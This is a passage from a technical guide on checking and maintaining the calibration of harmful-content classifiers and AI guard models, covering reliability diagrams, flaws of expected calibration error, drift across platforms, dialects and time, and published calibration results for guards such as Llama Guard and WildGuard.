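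A histogram of all the traffic, placed below the diagram, shows how many messages each point represents. For guard models, it is often very uneven. Liu and colleagues found that most verdicts from the guard models Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on one set of prompts had a confidence of over 90%. If messages from such a guard are sampled at random for labeling, the points in the middle of the diagram are based on few labels.

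**Uncertainty bands** help the operator decide whether a gap between the curve and the diagonal could be due to chance. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows where the points would usually fall if the classifier were calibrated. To compute it, the operator treats each score as the true probability, draws random labels from those probabilities, redraws the curve, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The band contains the middle 90% or 95% of these curves. A confidence band instead surrounds the observed curve and shows the plausible range for the true one.

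With the sample sizes in the worked example, the 95% consistency bands run from about 8% to 12% at a score of 0.1, from 40% to 60% at 0.5, and from 84% to 96% at 0.9. All three of the later points lie outside their bands. With a tenth as many labels, the bands would be about three times as wide, and only the point at 0.9 would lie outside its band.

These calculations assume that the messages are independent. If a sample contains 50 copies of the same spam message, they provide little more information than one copy, so the bands will be too narrow. The operator can remove near-duplicates before sampling, or compute the bands by resampling whole conversations or campaigns.

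**A logarithmic scale** is useful when most scores are low. Suppose 900,000 messages have scores of about 0.002 but 1% of them are harmful. That is 9,000 harmful messages, five times the 1,800 expected from the scores, but the gap on an ordinary diagram is 0.8 percentage points, which is barely visible. If both axes run in powers of ten from 0.001 to 1, the point lies well above the diagonal, because vertical distance now shows the ratio between the two rates.

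A bin with no harmful messages can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis because its observed rate is zero. The operator can instead draw a bar up to the highest plausible rate, which at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of labels in the bin. If none of 200 labelled messages is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

### Letting the data choose the bins

The choice of bins can greatly change how a reliability diagram looks. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots the same 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and the three diagrams look drastically different.

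Their alternative, called CORP, uses isotonic regression to fit a never-decreasing curve to the labels. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes the curve. It starts with each message in its own bin, ordered by score. Wherever the harm rate falls from one bin to the next, it merges the two bins and uses their combined rate, repeating until the rate never falls. Here is an example with eight messages.

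| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CORP estimate | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The message at 0.20 is harmful and the one at 0.30 isn't, so the algorithm merges them into a bin with a rate of 1/2. The next message is also harmless, so it joins the bin and the rate drops to 1/3. The messages at 0.70 and 0.80 form another bin. The operator doesn't choose the number of bins or their edges, so two people with the same data get the same diagram. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than fixed or equally filled bins at every sample size.

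CORP also has its own version of Murphy's decomposition. The miscalibration component (MCB) is the average penalty of the original scores minus that of the CORP estimates. The discrimination component (DSC) is the penalty of always giving the base rate minus that of the CORP estimates. Neither can be negative. The parts always add up exactly, whereas those in Murphy's formula don't when each bin contains many different scores. The two methods agree in the worked example because there are only three scores and the harm rate rises with the score.

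The rain forecasts show why the split is useful. A forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Its MCB was 0.066 and its DSC was 0.044, so recalibration would have cut its Brier score to 0.200. Of the four forecasts compared, it was the worst as issued but would have been second best after recalibration. This estimated improvement is somewhat too large, because the researchers fitted and tested the recalibration curve on the same 86 days.

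Isotonic regression also inflates MCB, because it fits some of the noise in the labels. Even a calibrated classifier usually has an MCB above zero. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the curve on one part of the data and measuring the error on another.

CORP also assumes that the chance of harm never falls as the score rises. A toxicity classifier could break this assumption by giving its highest scores to messages that quote abuse in order to report it. CORP would then draw a flat line where the true curve goes down. An operator who sees a long flat stretch near the top of the score range should read some of the messages with those scores.

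### The faults of expected calibration error

ECE averages the absolute gap between the mean score and the share of harmful messages in each bin, weighting each bin by its share of the messages. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as the calibration metric that scientific publications usually report. ECE is easy to explain, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, and a classifier that scores every message at the base rate has an ECE of 0.

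**ECE depends on the bins.** If a bin contains some scores that are too low and others that are too high, the errors cancel. In the worked example, the later ECE is 0.08 when each score has its own bin. It falls to 0.05 if the scores 0.1 and 0.5 share a bin, and to 0 with only one bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, found a similar effect in an image classifier. With 15 bins, its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice as large.

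When a classifier repeats the same few scores, its ECE can also depend on the number of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to state its confidence in its answers to a multiple-choice test, and most of the stated confidences clustered around values such as 95 and 100. Moving from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

Even without bins, ECE can jump after a negligible change in the scores. Suppose half of all messages are harmful and every message has a score of 0.5, so the ECE is 0. If the scores of the harmful messages rise to 0.501 and those of the harmless ones fall to 0.499, the ECE rises to 0.499, because every message at 0.501 is harmful and none at 0.499 is. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses an example of this kind to show that ECE is discontinuous. Binned ECE can jump in the same way when scores are close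 to a bin edge, so a change in rounding might look like calibration decay.

**ECE is too high in small samples.** Random variation in the labels produces gaps in both directions, and because ECE takes absolute values, these gaps add up instead of cancelling out. The classifier in the worked example is perfectly calibrated at launch, but its ECE would still average about 0.04 on 100 new messages drawn in the same proportions, and about 0.013 on 1,000. An operator who labelled fewer messages each month could therefore see ECE rise while calibration stayed the same.

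*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated how many labels it takes to detect calibration error when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Detecting a 2% error took over 10,000 labels. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. The requirement will differ for other score distributions, but a few hundred labels can't show that a classifier is well calibrated.

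**Errors can cancel between groups.** In the earlier example of a news site and a gaming forum, a score of 0.3 was right on average, so ECE would be 0, but it was wrong by 20 percentage points on each site. Finer score bins don't help, because the messages have the same score. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that errors in a small group may also carry too little weight to affect the overall figure.

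The simplest remedy is to draw a separate diagram for each language, community or product that has enough labels. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" for cases where the operator doesn't know which groups to compare. It divides the messages in each bin into the two groups whose harm rates differ most. The operator should check these divisions on new labels, because a search for the largest difference will also find differences that are due to chance.

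**ECE often measures confidence, not the probability of harm.** Many papers calculate ECE from a classifier's confidence in its verdict, which can be calibrated even when its harm scores aren't. When harm is rare, this can hide serious errors. Suppose a guard gives 980 messages a score of 0.05, of which 39 are harmful, and 20 messages a score of 0.95, of which 9 are harmful. The guard is 95% confident in every verdict and correct on 950 of the 1,000, so its ECE is zero, even though only 45% of the messages it scored 0.95 are harmful.

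The guard is 95% confident in every verdict, and 941 + 9 = 950 of its 1,000 verdicts are correct. Its confidence ECE is therefore 0, even though more than half of the messages it calls unsafe are harmless. The ECE calculated from the harm scores is 0.02, which still looks small because only 2% of messages have the poorly calibrated high score. An operator who blocks messages with high scores should report the error for those scores separately.

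Liu and colleagues measured the confidence version for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, so even the best guards were badly miscalibrated. The original Llama Guard ranged from 9.0% to 68.1% across sets of prompts. These results are good evidence that a guard's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy, but they don't show how often a message with a harm score of 0.9 is harmful in a particular operator's traffic.

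### Corrected and smoothed versions

A debiased estimate subtracts the error that random labels would produce by themselves. It works with squared gaps, so it estimates Murphy's reliability term and not ECE. In the version that Kumar and colleagues analyse, a bin with n labels, a mean score of s and a harm rate of h contributes

(s − h)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1),

weighted by its share of the messages. In the worked example, this reduces the later reliability term from 0.0105 to 0.0099. At launch, the estimate is slightly below zero (−0.0004), which simply means that the sample shows no miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of labels required grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas for the uncorrected estimate it grows with the number of bins itself.

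The correction is especially important when testing whether a classifier is calibrated. *T-Cal* (2022) constructs a miscalibrated classifier whose uncorrected statistic tends to be lower than a calibrated classifier's, so a test based on that statistic would miss the miscalibration.

Roelofs and colleagues propose a different method, ECE-sweep. It divides the messages into bins of equal size and increases the number of bins as long as the harm rate rises from each bin to the next. They tested whether each measure would select the best way to recalibrate each of ten image classifiers. ECE-sweep was right for seven and ordinary ECE for three. Debiased estimates were more accurate for classifiers already well calibrated.

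Both methods work better when bins hold equal numbers of messages than when they have equal width, but equal-count bins need care when high scores are rare. If 1% of messages score above 0.7 and there are 15 such bins, the top bin contains nearly 7% of all messages, so the scores that lead to blocking are grouped with many much lower ones. An operator who has sampled separately from several score bands should keep those bands separate in the analysis.

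*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) introduces SmoothECE, a measure of calibration error that doesn't use bins. At each point on the score scale, SmoothECE averages the differences between labels and scores, giving the most weight to messages with nearby scores. It then averages the absolute values of these results over the whole scale. The width of the averaging is set automatically, and tiny changes in the scores barely change the result. The accompanying free Python package, relplot, draws the matching reliability diagram with uncertainty bands.

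The method averages over a wider range of scores as the calibration error grows, which can be a problem for rare harms. If it averages over a distance of about 0.02, it barely distinguishes scores of 0.001 and 0.01. Błasiok and Nakkiran show that the theory also holds for other distance measures, including differences in log-odds, which would keep low scores apart.

The operator can also sort the messages by score and plot a running total of the differences, label minus score. Where the plot is level, the scores are calibrated; where it rises, they are too low, and where it falls, they are too high. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, propose such plots because they require no choice of bin width. However, they are harder to read, since the error at a given score appears as a slope rather than a height.

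### Which measure to use

A good default for routine checks is the average Brier score with its MCB and DSC components, plus a CORP diagram with consistency bands. If harm is rare, the operator should add log loss and a diagram with logarithmic axes. ECE is mainly useful for comparison with published results, and only if they use the same bins and definition.

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
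|---|---|---|
| Have the scores become worse overall? | Average Brier score or log loss | Both also change with the base rate |
| How much could recalibration help? | Reliability, or MCB on labels not used to fit the curve | Says nothing about lost resolution |
| Has the classifier become worse at separating harmful from harmless messages? | Resolution, DSC or AUC | The first two also depend on the base rate |
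| Which scores are wrong, and in which direction? | CORP diagram | Hides any range where harm falls as scores rise |
| Could the error be due to chance? | Consistency bands or a debiased estimate | Duplicates make the evidence look stronger than it is |
| Are very low scores correct? | Log loss and a diagram with logarithmic axes | Requires many labels for low-scoring messages |
| Can the operator trust the scores that lead to blocking? | Harm rate among messages just above the threshold, with a confidence interval | An overall average can hide the error |
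| Are the scores correct for each community or language? | A separate diagram for each group | Small groups need extra labels |

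## Look for drift from changing language, communities and base rates

A calibration curve can move when an operator uses the same classifier on another platform, when harmful messages become more or less common, or when people start writing about new topics in new words. Researchers have measured the effect of a new platform directly, with labelled samples. Evidence about change over time is weaker, because nearly all of it concerns accuracy rather than calibration.

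### The same score on different platforms

Vidgen and colleagues drew the tweets they labelled from 8.93 million that mentioned or replied to 2,620 candidates in the last weeks before Britain's 2017 general election. They took the majority vote of the five annotators as the correct label and fitted a smooth curve from Perspective's scores to the probability of toxicity. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2. They did the same for a hate speech classifier that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, using another 1,000 tweets and five other annotators. For that classifier, the estimated probability of hate never rose above 0.4, even at the highest scores.

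Perspective still ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899 against 0.745 for the other classifier, so recalibration could correct much of its error. A correction fitted to 80% of the labelled tweets cut the Brier score on the remaining 20% from 0.25 to 0.06. The gain would differ in ordinary traffic, because these tweets were spread evenly over the score range. The study measured calibration at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the scores had ever fitted these tweets better.

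Wu and Resnick compared Perspective's toxicity scores on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They collected comments on the same news stories, with an equal number per story from each platform. Paid workers in the United States labelled about 1,150 comments from each platform, all from August 2021. Five workers judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. Perspective's scores were too high on all three platforms, but by different amounts. At a score of 0.5, a YouTube comment was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment.

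The researchers also estimated the toxic share of comments for every week of 2022 in two ways, without labelling more comments. One method assumed that the curves from August 2021 still held, and the other assumed label shift, meaning that only the base rate had changed. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter appeared more toxic than Reddit under the first assumption but less toxic under the second. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did, and the researchers couldn't check it directly without new labels.

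### How a change in the base rate moves the scores

Under label shift, a short formula gives the correct new score. Write π for the old base rate and π′ for the new one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a message with score s is harmful are

P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first bracket compares how often harmful and harmless messages get the score s. Label shift leaves it unchanged, so only the second bracket, the prior odds, is different afterwards. Dividing the new equation by the old one gives

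new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

If the base rate rises from 2% to 6%, the prior odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0638, which multiplies the odds for every message by 3.13. A message with a calibrated score of 0.5 had odds of 1 before the change. Its odds are now 3.13, so its score should be 3.13 / 4.13, or about 0.76.

| Score that was calibrated before | Correct score after a rise from 2% to 6% | Correct score after a fall from 6% to 2% |
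|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

When the base rate of harmful messages falls, a blocked message is more likely to be harmless. Among messages that score 0.9, the harmless share grows from 10% to 26%.

The correction adds the same amount, here ln 3.13 = 1.14, to every message's z, the number that goes into the sigmoid function. An operator with two labelled samples can therefore check for label shift by plotting both curves in log-odds. Label shift moves the whole curve up or down by a constant, so a change in the curve's shape suggests something else. Once the operator knows the new base rate, which can sometimes be estimated without labels, the correction is a single addition.

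The formula can also be used to check whether a lower base rate explains the election tweet results. If a score of 0.7 was correct on Perspective's half-toxic reference set, a base rate of about 10% among the tweets would by itself lower the correct probability to 0.2. But the same correction predicts about 180 toxic tweets in a sample of 1,000 spread evenly over the scores, and no annotator found more than 103, so the lower base rate can be at most part of the explanation. The annotators may have had a stricter idea of toxicity, or the tweets may have differed from Perspective's training data in other ways.

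### When different messages share a score

Covariate shift can move the curve too, as in the earlier example of the news site and the gaming forum. Wu and Resnick explain why. The curve is an average over all the different messages x that receive the same score:

P(Y = 1 | s) = Σ P(Y = 1 | x) × P(x | s).

Covariate shift keeps the first factor fixed but can change the second, which is the mix of messages at that score.

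A score can be calibrated overall but much less accurate for a small group than for a large one. Suppose 1,000 messages a day score 0.4. Of these, 900 are in the majority's dialect and 42% of them are harmful, while 100 are in a minority dialect and 22% of them are harmful. The total is 378 + 22 = 400 harmful messages, so the score is exactly right overall, but it is 2 percentage points too low for the majority dialect and 18 points too high for the minority one. If the minority dialect's share of these messages then grows to 40%, the harm rate at this score falls to 34%.

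At other scores, the two groups may have the same harm rate, and the curve won't move there. Covariate shift can therefore change the curve at some scores but not others, and adding a constant to the log-odds won't correct this.

### Dialects, languages and identity groups

Classifiers treat some groups' speech differently. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes two 2019 studies of African American English. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets, and all five predicted abuse more often in African American English than in Standard American English.

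A difference in scores between dialects doesn't prove a difference in calibration. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran the open classifier toxic-bert on samples of 10,000 texts and got an average toxicity score of 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for Standard American English. No one labelled the texts, so some of that gap could reflect differences in what people wrote. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) trained a language model on text with toxic material filtered out, had it continue tweets in both dialects, and collected human ratings of the continuations. Automatic scores were substantially higher after prompts in African American English, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity, so the scores exaggerated the difference in that experiment.

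But human labels can share the classifier's bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also cites a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If such annotators label the sample, the classifier's scores for the dialect can look calibrated even when they are too high. Operators checking a dialect's calibration curve should therefore include annotators who speak it.

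Differences between languages can be even larger. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) ran Perspective on German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and on English machine translations of them. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. On average, moderating by score would have flagged about four times as many tweets in German as in translation. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation, which makes it less likely that the translation software caused the gap by softening insults. A handful of exact values also accounted for more than 10% of scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault in the model. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which language's scores were closer to the truth. Even so, a platform that expanded into Germany would have needed a new calibration curve.

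Calibration can also vary with the group a comment mentions. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on Civil Comments, a public collection of 1.8 million comments from news sites, and tested it on 20,000 others. The overall ECE was 0.013, and it was 0.010 for the 18,217 comments that mentioned no identity group. For comments that mentioned one of eight groups, it ranged from 0.039 (women) to 0.144 (Jewish people). Temperature scaling didn't help, because the scores were already well calibrated for most comments and the best single temperature was therefore 1, which leaves scores unchanged.

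These group figures probably overstate the problem, because small samples inflate ECE. The test set had only 83 comments about Jewish people, and the largest group had 566. ECE also doesn't show whether a group's scores were too high or too low. Other results suggest that at least some were too high. The error rate for comments that mentioned white people was 20 percentage points above the rate for comments with no identity group. One harmless comment, "His skin is white like the Clintons", scored 0.91.

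Retraining can make such differences worse. When Surana gave comments from rare groups more weight in training, the model became better at ranking harmless comments about each of the eight groups below toxic comments about other things. But the excess ECE rose from 0.077 to 0.232 for comments about white people and from 0.085 to 0.230 for comments about black people. After any retraining, the operator should check each group's calibration again, even if ranking-based fairness measures have improved.

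### What studies of change over time have measured

The direct way to measure calibration decay is to keep one classifier fixed, label a new random sample of its live traffic every month, and draw a calibration curve each time. Very few studies relabel live traffic for a fixed classifier over several months, and those on hate speech have generally reported accuracy rather than calibration. They usually measure precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful messages that are flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

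Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) came closest in *Time of Your Hate*. They trained an Italian language model, AlBERTo, on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested it on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each, from September 2018 to February 2019. The tweets came from a project that monitors hate speech against immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Precision fell by almost two-thirds, which the researchers attributed mainly to changing language and topics.

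But the share of hateful tweets also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%. The odds formula applies to yes-or-no verdicts as well as scores, so it can show how far precision would have fallen if only the base rate had changed since September.

| Month | Hateful tweets | Precision | Precision expected from the base rate alone | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 32.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| October 2018 | 17.1% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
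| November 2018 | 15.8% | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| December 2018 | 15.9% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| January 2019 | 9.8% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| February 2019 | 8.6% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

The change in base rate accounts for nearly all of the fall in precision. But recall also changed, which wouldn't happen under pure label shift. The figures imply that the classifier flagged about 29% of tweets in September and 28% in February. If the only change had been that hateful tweets became rarer, it should have flagged about 20% in February. The labels may have drifted. Florio and colleagues used the same annotators throughout, but suspect that the example tweets in the guidelines, which dated from earlier years, had become a poor guide to the new ones. If so, some of the apparent fall in hate came from the labelling. Relabelling a fixed set of tweets each month would have helped to show whether the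 labels drifted.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) split five datasets in four languages into training and test sets in two ways, at random and by date. Every set had the same proportion of abusive posts, so a change in base rate could not explain a difference in results. On English tweets that spanned 33 months, the language model RoBERTa had an F1 score of 83.3 with the random split and 66.3 with the split by date, which tested it on the latest tweets. On tweets from a single ten-day period, the two scores differed by only 0.5 points. The study measured accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but not calibration.

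Most of the large drop came from a change of topic. Many of the abusive tweets in the later part of the 33-month dataset were about contestants on an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, while the earlier part had hardly any. A version of RoBERTa already trained on hate speech caught 84% of abusive tweets with the random split but only 40% of the latest ones. The tweets it flagged were slightly more likely to be abusive than before. Abusive tweets on the new topic evidently scored below the threshold, so many low scores were probably too low, but nobody plotted a calibration curve to confirm this.

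The result may not carry over to other streams, because the dataset's builders used the show's name as a search term. On a Chinese dataset that covered eight years and was gathered with general terms about gender, F1 fell by only 0.7 points. Classifier decay seems to depend less on how much time has passed than on whether a new event brings new targets. An operator might therefore label an extra sample after an election, a war or a sudden online quarrel instead of waiting for the next scheduled check.

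New meanings for old words are harder to spot than new topics. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, searched more than 21,000 candidate terms for everyday words that have become insults but kept their harmless sense. They found 19, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", but didn't test a classifier on them. A classifier that learned the older use would give both senses a low score, and the harm rate at that score would rise as the insult spread. This is covariate shift if the surrounding text makes the sense clear, and a better classifier could then separate the two. It is concept shift if the same sentence once passed as harmless and now offends, which makes the old training labels wrong.

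A stable average score doesn't rule out drift either. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on earlier Civil Comments and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. The average score fell by only 0.0007 from the earlier comments, but the share of all comments that were toxic and missed rose by 1.2 percentage points, and the share of all comments that attacked someone's identity rose by 3.3 points. The researchers sampled comments by year and label, which made about half of the test set toxic, so these rates don't describe live traffic. They reported recall and accuracy but no calibration curve.

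*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and moderation services on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most became worse at recognising hateful posts over that period. The F1 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model now several generations old, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts, while Perspective's varied between 0.35 and 0.51 without a clear trend. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations between words and hate.

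A falling base rate is a simpler explanation for much of GPT-4o's decline. Another model, FLAN-T5-small, recognised no hateful posts in any year, and its F1 on harmless posts implies that the hateful share of the sample fell from about 50% to 29%. If GPT-4o had kept the same error rates on hateful and harmless posts as in 2017, its F1 would still have dropped to about 0.63. Anyone who compares F1 or precision between months should first work out how much the base rate alone would have changed it.

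The researchers also replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word with the same meaning. The verdict should have stayed the same, but GPT-4o changed it for 9.4% of the sentences and Perspective for 2.9%. Six of the 20 systems changed more than 10% of their verdicts. The study measured only F1 and changed verdicts, so it can't show whether calibration changed.

The researchers ranked the systems on four standard hate speech benchmarks and compared these rankings with the ones from the Reddit posts and the new words. Most of the correlations were slightly negative, and every 90% confidence interval included zero. A high rank on a fixed benchmark was therefore no evidence that a classifier would perform well on later language.

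## Recheck the scores when AI models produce new kinds of output

The text that a response guard reads can change overnight when an operator replaces the AI system that writes it, whereas people's language usually changes gradually. The new system may refuse fewer requests, write longer answers or start using tools. Any of these can change how often an answer with a given score is harmful, even if the guard doesn't change. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) ran the same copied-text classifier on 192 legitimate replies from each of two OpenAI models. It wrongly flagged 70 replies from GPT-6 Luna and 98 from GPT-6.1 Sol.

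### Nine guards and ten response models

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on calibration. The nine guard models they tested, all from 2023 and 2024, had average calibration errors above 10%. Six classify both prompts and responses, and three classify only responses. Because guards and benchmarks divide harm into different categories, the researchers reduced every label to safe or unsafe. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 equal-width bins.

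WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses. Six of the nine guards tended to be overconfident. These averages are a poor guide to calibration on live traffic, partly because two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts, so guards can't raise false alarms on them. The original Llama Guard had its worst result on one of those two.

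The researchers also calculated ECE separately for the answers that each of ten language models had given to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules.

| Guard | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5% (Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) | 31.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8% (Qwen) | 39.4% (Zephyr) | 24.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1% (Qwen) | 36.5% (Koala) | 27.8% |
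| Aegis Defensive | 22.2% (Solar) | 40.8% (Llama 2) | 31.4% |
| Aegis Permissive | 17.4% (Qwen) | 36.3% (Starling) | 27.6% |
| HarmBench-Llama | 6.4% (Qwen) | 26.7% (Koala) | 20.1% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 3.0% (Qwen) | 30.1% (Solar) | 18.6% |
| MD-Judge | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) | 21.2% |
| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) | 19.8% |

Each model contributed only 33 to 69 answers, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences. On 50 answers, even a perfectly calibrated guard would average an ECE of about 12% if its confidences were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, or about 2.5% if they were all close to 95%. Llama Guard's 39-point range is too wide for chance alone to explain.

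Liu and colleagues suggest that some guards were trained on answers from too few models. Llama Guard's training answers came from Meta's own models and the Aegis guards' came from Mistral, while WildGuard and the two HarmBench guards were trained on more varied answers. Those last three guards have the lowest average ECE, which fits this explanation. But WildGuard's ECE varies by 28 points between response models, more than either Aegis guard's. The HarmBench guards may also have done better because the test answers came from HarmBench's own validation set.

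Another possible cause is that some models gave in to the attacks more often than others. Suppose a guard scores every answer either 0.05 or 0.95, so it is 95% confident in each verdict, and it gives 0.95 to half of the harmful answers and none of the harmless ones. If 10% of a model's answers are harmful, 95% of the guard's verdicts are right and its ECE is 0. If 80% of another model's answers are harmful, only 60% of the verdicts are right and the ECE is 35%. About 5% of the answers that score 0.05 are harmful for the first model, and 67% for the second. This is label shift, and it can occur even when the models write in the same style.

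The results for Llama 2 fit this explanation. If Llama 2 refused most of the attacks, most of its answers were harmless, so a guard that misses a lot of harm would look well calibrated on them, and a guard that raises many false alarms would look poorly calibrated. Llama Guard had its lowest ECE on Llama 2's answers, while Aegis Defensive, which leans towards "unsafe" even when the input is blank, had its highest. Calibration curves for each response model, along with the share of its answers that were harmful, would help separate the two explanations.

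### Scores that depend on the request

A response guard usually reads the user's request as well as the answer, and the request can affect the score too much. Liu and colleagues replaced answers with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank answers an average 63% probability of being safe when the request was safe, but only 16% when the request was unsafe.

*Safety Reconstructed* tested the same weakness by pairing each of 250 safe answers first with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. The share of answers that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe requests. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own guard. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses.

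This weakness could make scores too high after an upgrade to a safer model. Suppose the old model complied with half of all harmful requests, and the guard learned to score every answer to such a request 0.5. If the new model complies with only 5%, the guard will still score those answers 0.5 because it relies on the request, and that score is ten times the new compliance rate.

### How well calibrated are current guards?

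*Safety Reconstructed* compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guards in 2026, and the table shows six of the 13. The ranking uses the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six benchmarks (higher is better). The other columns are averaged over those six benchmarks and a seventh that contains only harmless prompts (lower is better).

| Guard | Ranking | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
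| LLaDA-Guard | 0.927 | 0.0875 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking, but it made many mistakes with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard had the best ECE, Brier score and log loss of all 13 guards. Even so, its ECE ranged from 1.9% on one benchmark to 16% on another.

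A newer guard isn't necessarily better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 was worse than Llama Guard 3 on all four measures. Its log loss was 1.69, much worse than the 0.69 it would have got by giving every message a score of 0.5, so it must have made some extremely confident mistakes.

The best guards' ECE has fallen since 2024, from 14.4% for prompts to under 9%, but this may not mean that guards have improved, because the two studies measured different ECEs even for the same guards. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 14.5% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 7.7% in *Safety Reconstructed*. For WildGuard, the figures were 19.8% and 8.0%. The gap was larger for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, whose ECE on OpenAI's moderation benchmark was 28.8% in *Safety Reconstructed* and 4.5% in *UniGuard*. *Safety Reconstructed* ran this guard in "strict" mode, which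 treats borderline content as unsafe, and this may explain part of the difference. Operators therefore have to measure calibration with the exact settings they use in production.

### Reasoning guards and all-or-nothing scores

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na compared one of them with ResponseGuard, which computes a score directly. ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, while the reasoning guard gave 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. The comparison covers only one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks, but other researchers have found the same pattern.

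In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) showed how such scores arise. They interrupted a model after each token of its reasoning and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability started at 9% and ended at 99%. On average, it rose steadily during the reasoning that led to false alarms. By the time the model reaches its verdict, the text it has written already points to one answer, so that answer gets nearly all the probability. The score then mostly reflects whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

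All-or-nothing scores prevent operators from adjusting the false positive rate by changing the threshold. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 80 of 100 harmful messages and 150 of 1,000 harmless ones, and 0 to the rest. Every threshold between 0 and 1 flags the same 230 messages, and the false positive rate is 15%. An operator who can accept a rate of only 1% can flag at most 10 of those 150 harmless messages, but the scores don't distinguish them from the harmful ones. Flagging a random subset of the 230 to meet that limit would catch only about five harmful messages. Recalibration could replace the score of 1 with the correct probability, about 35%, but it couldn't separate messages that share a score.

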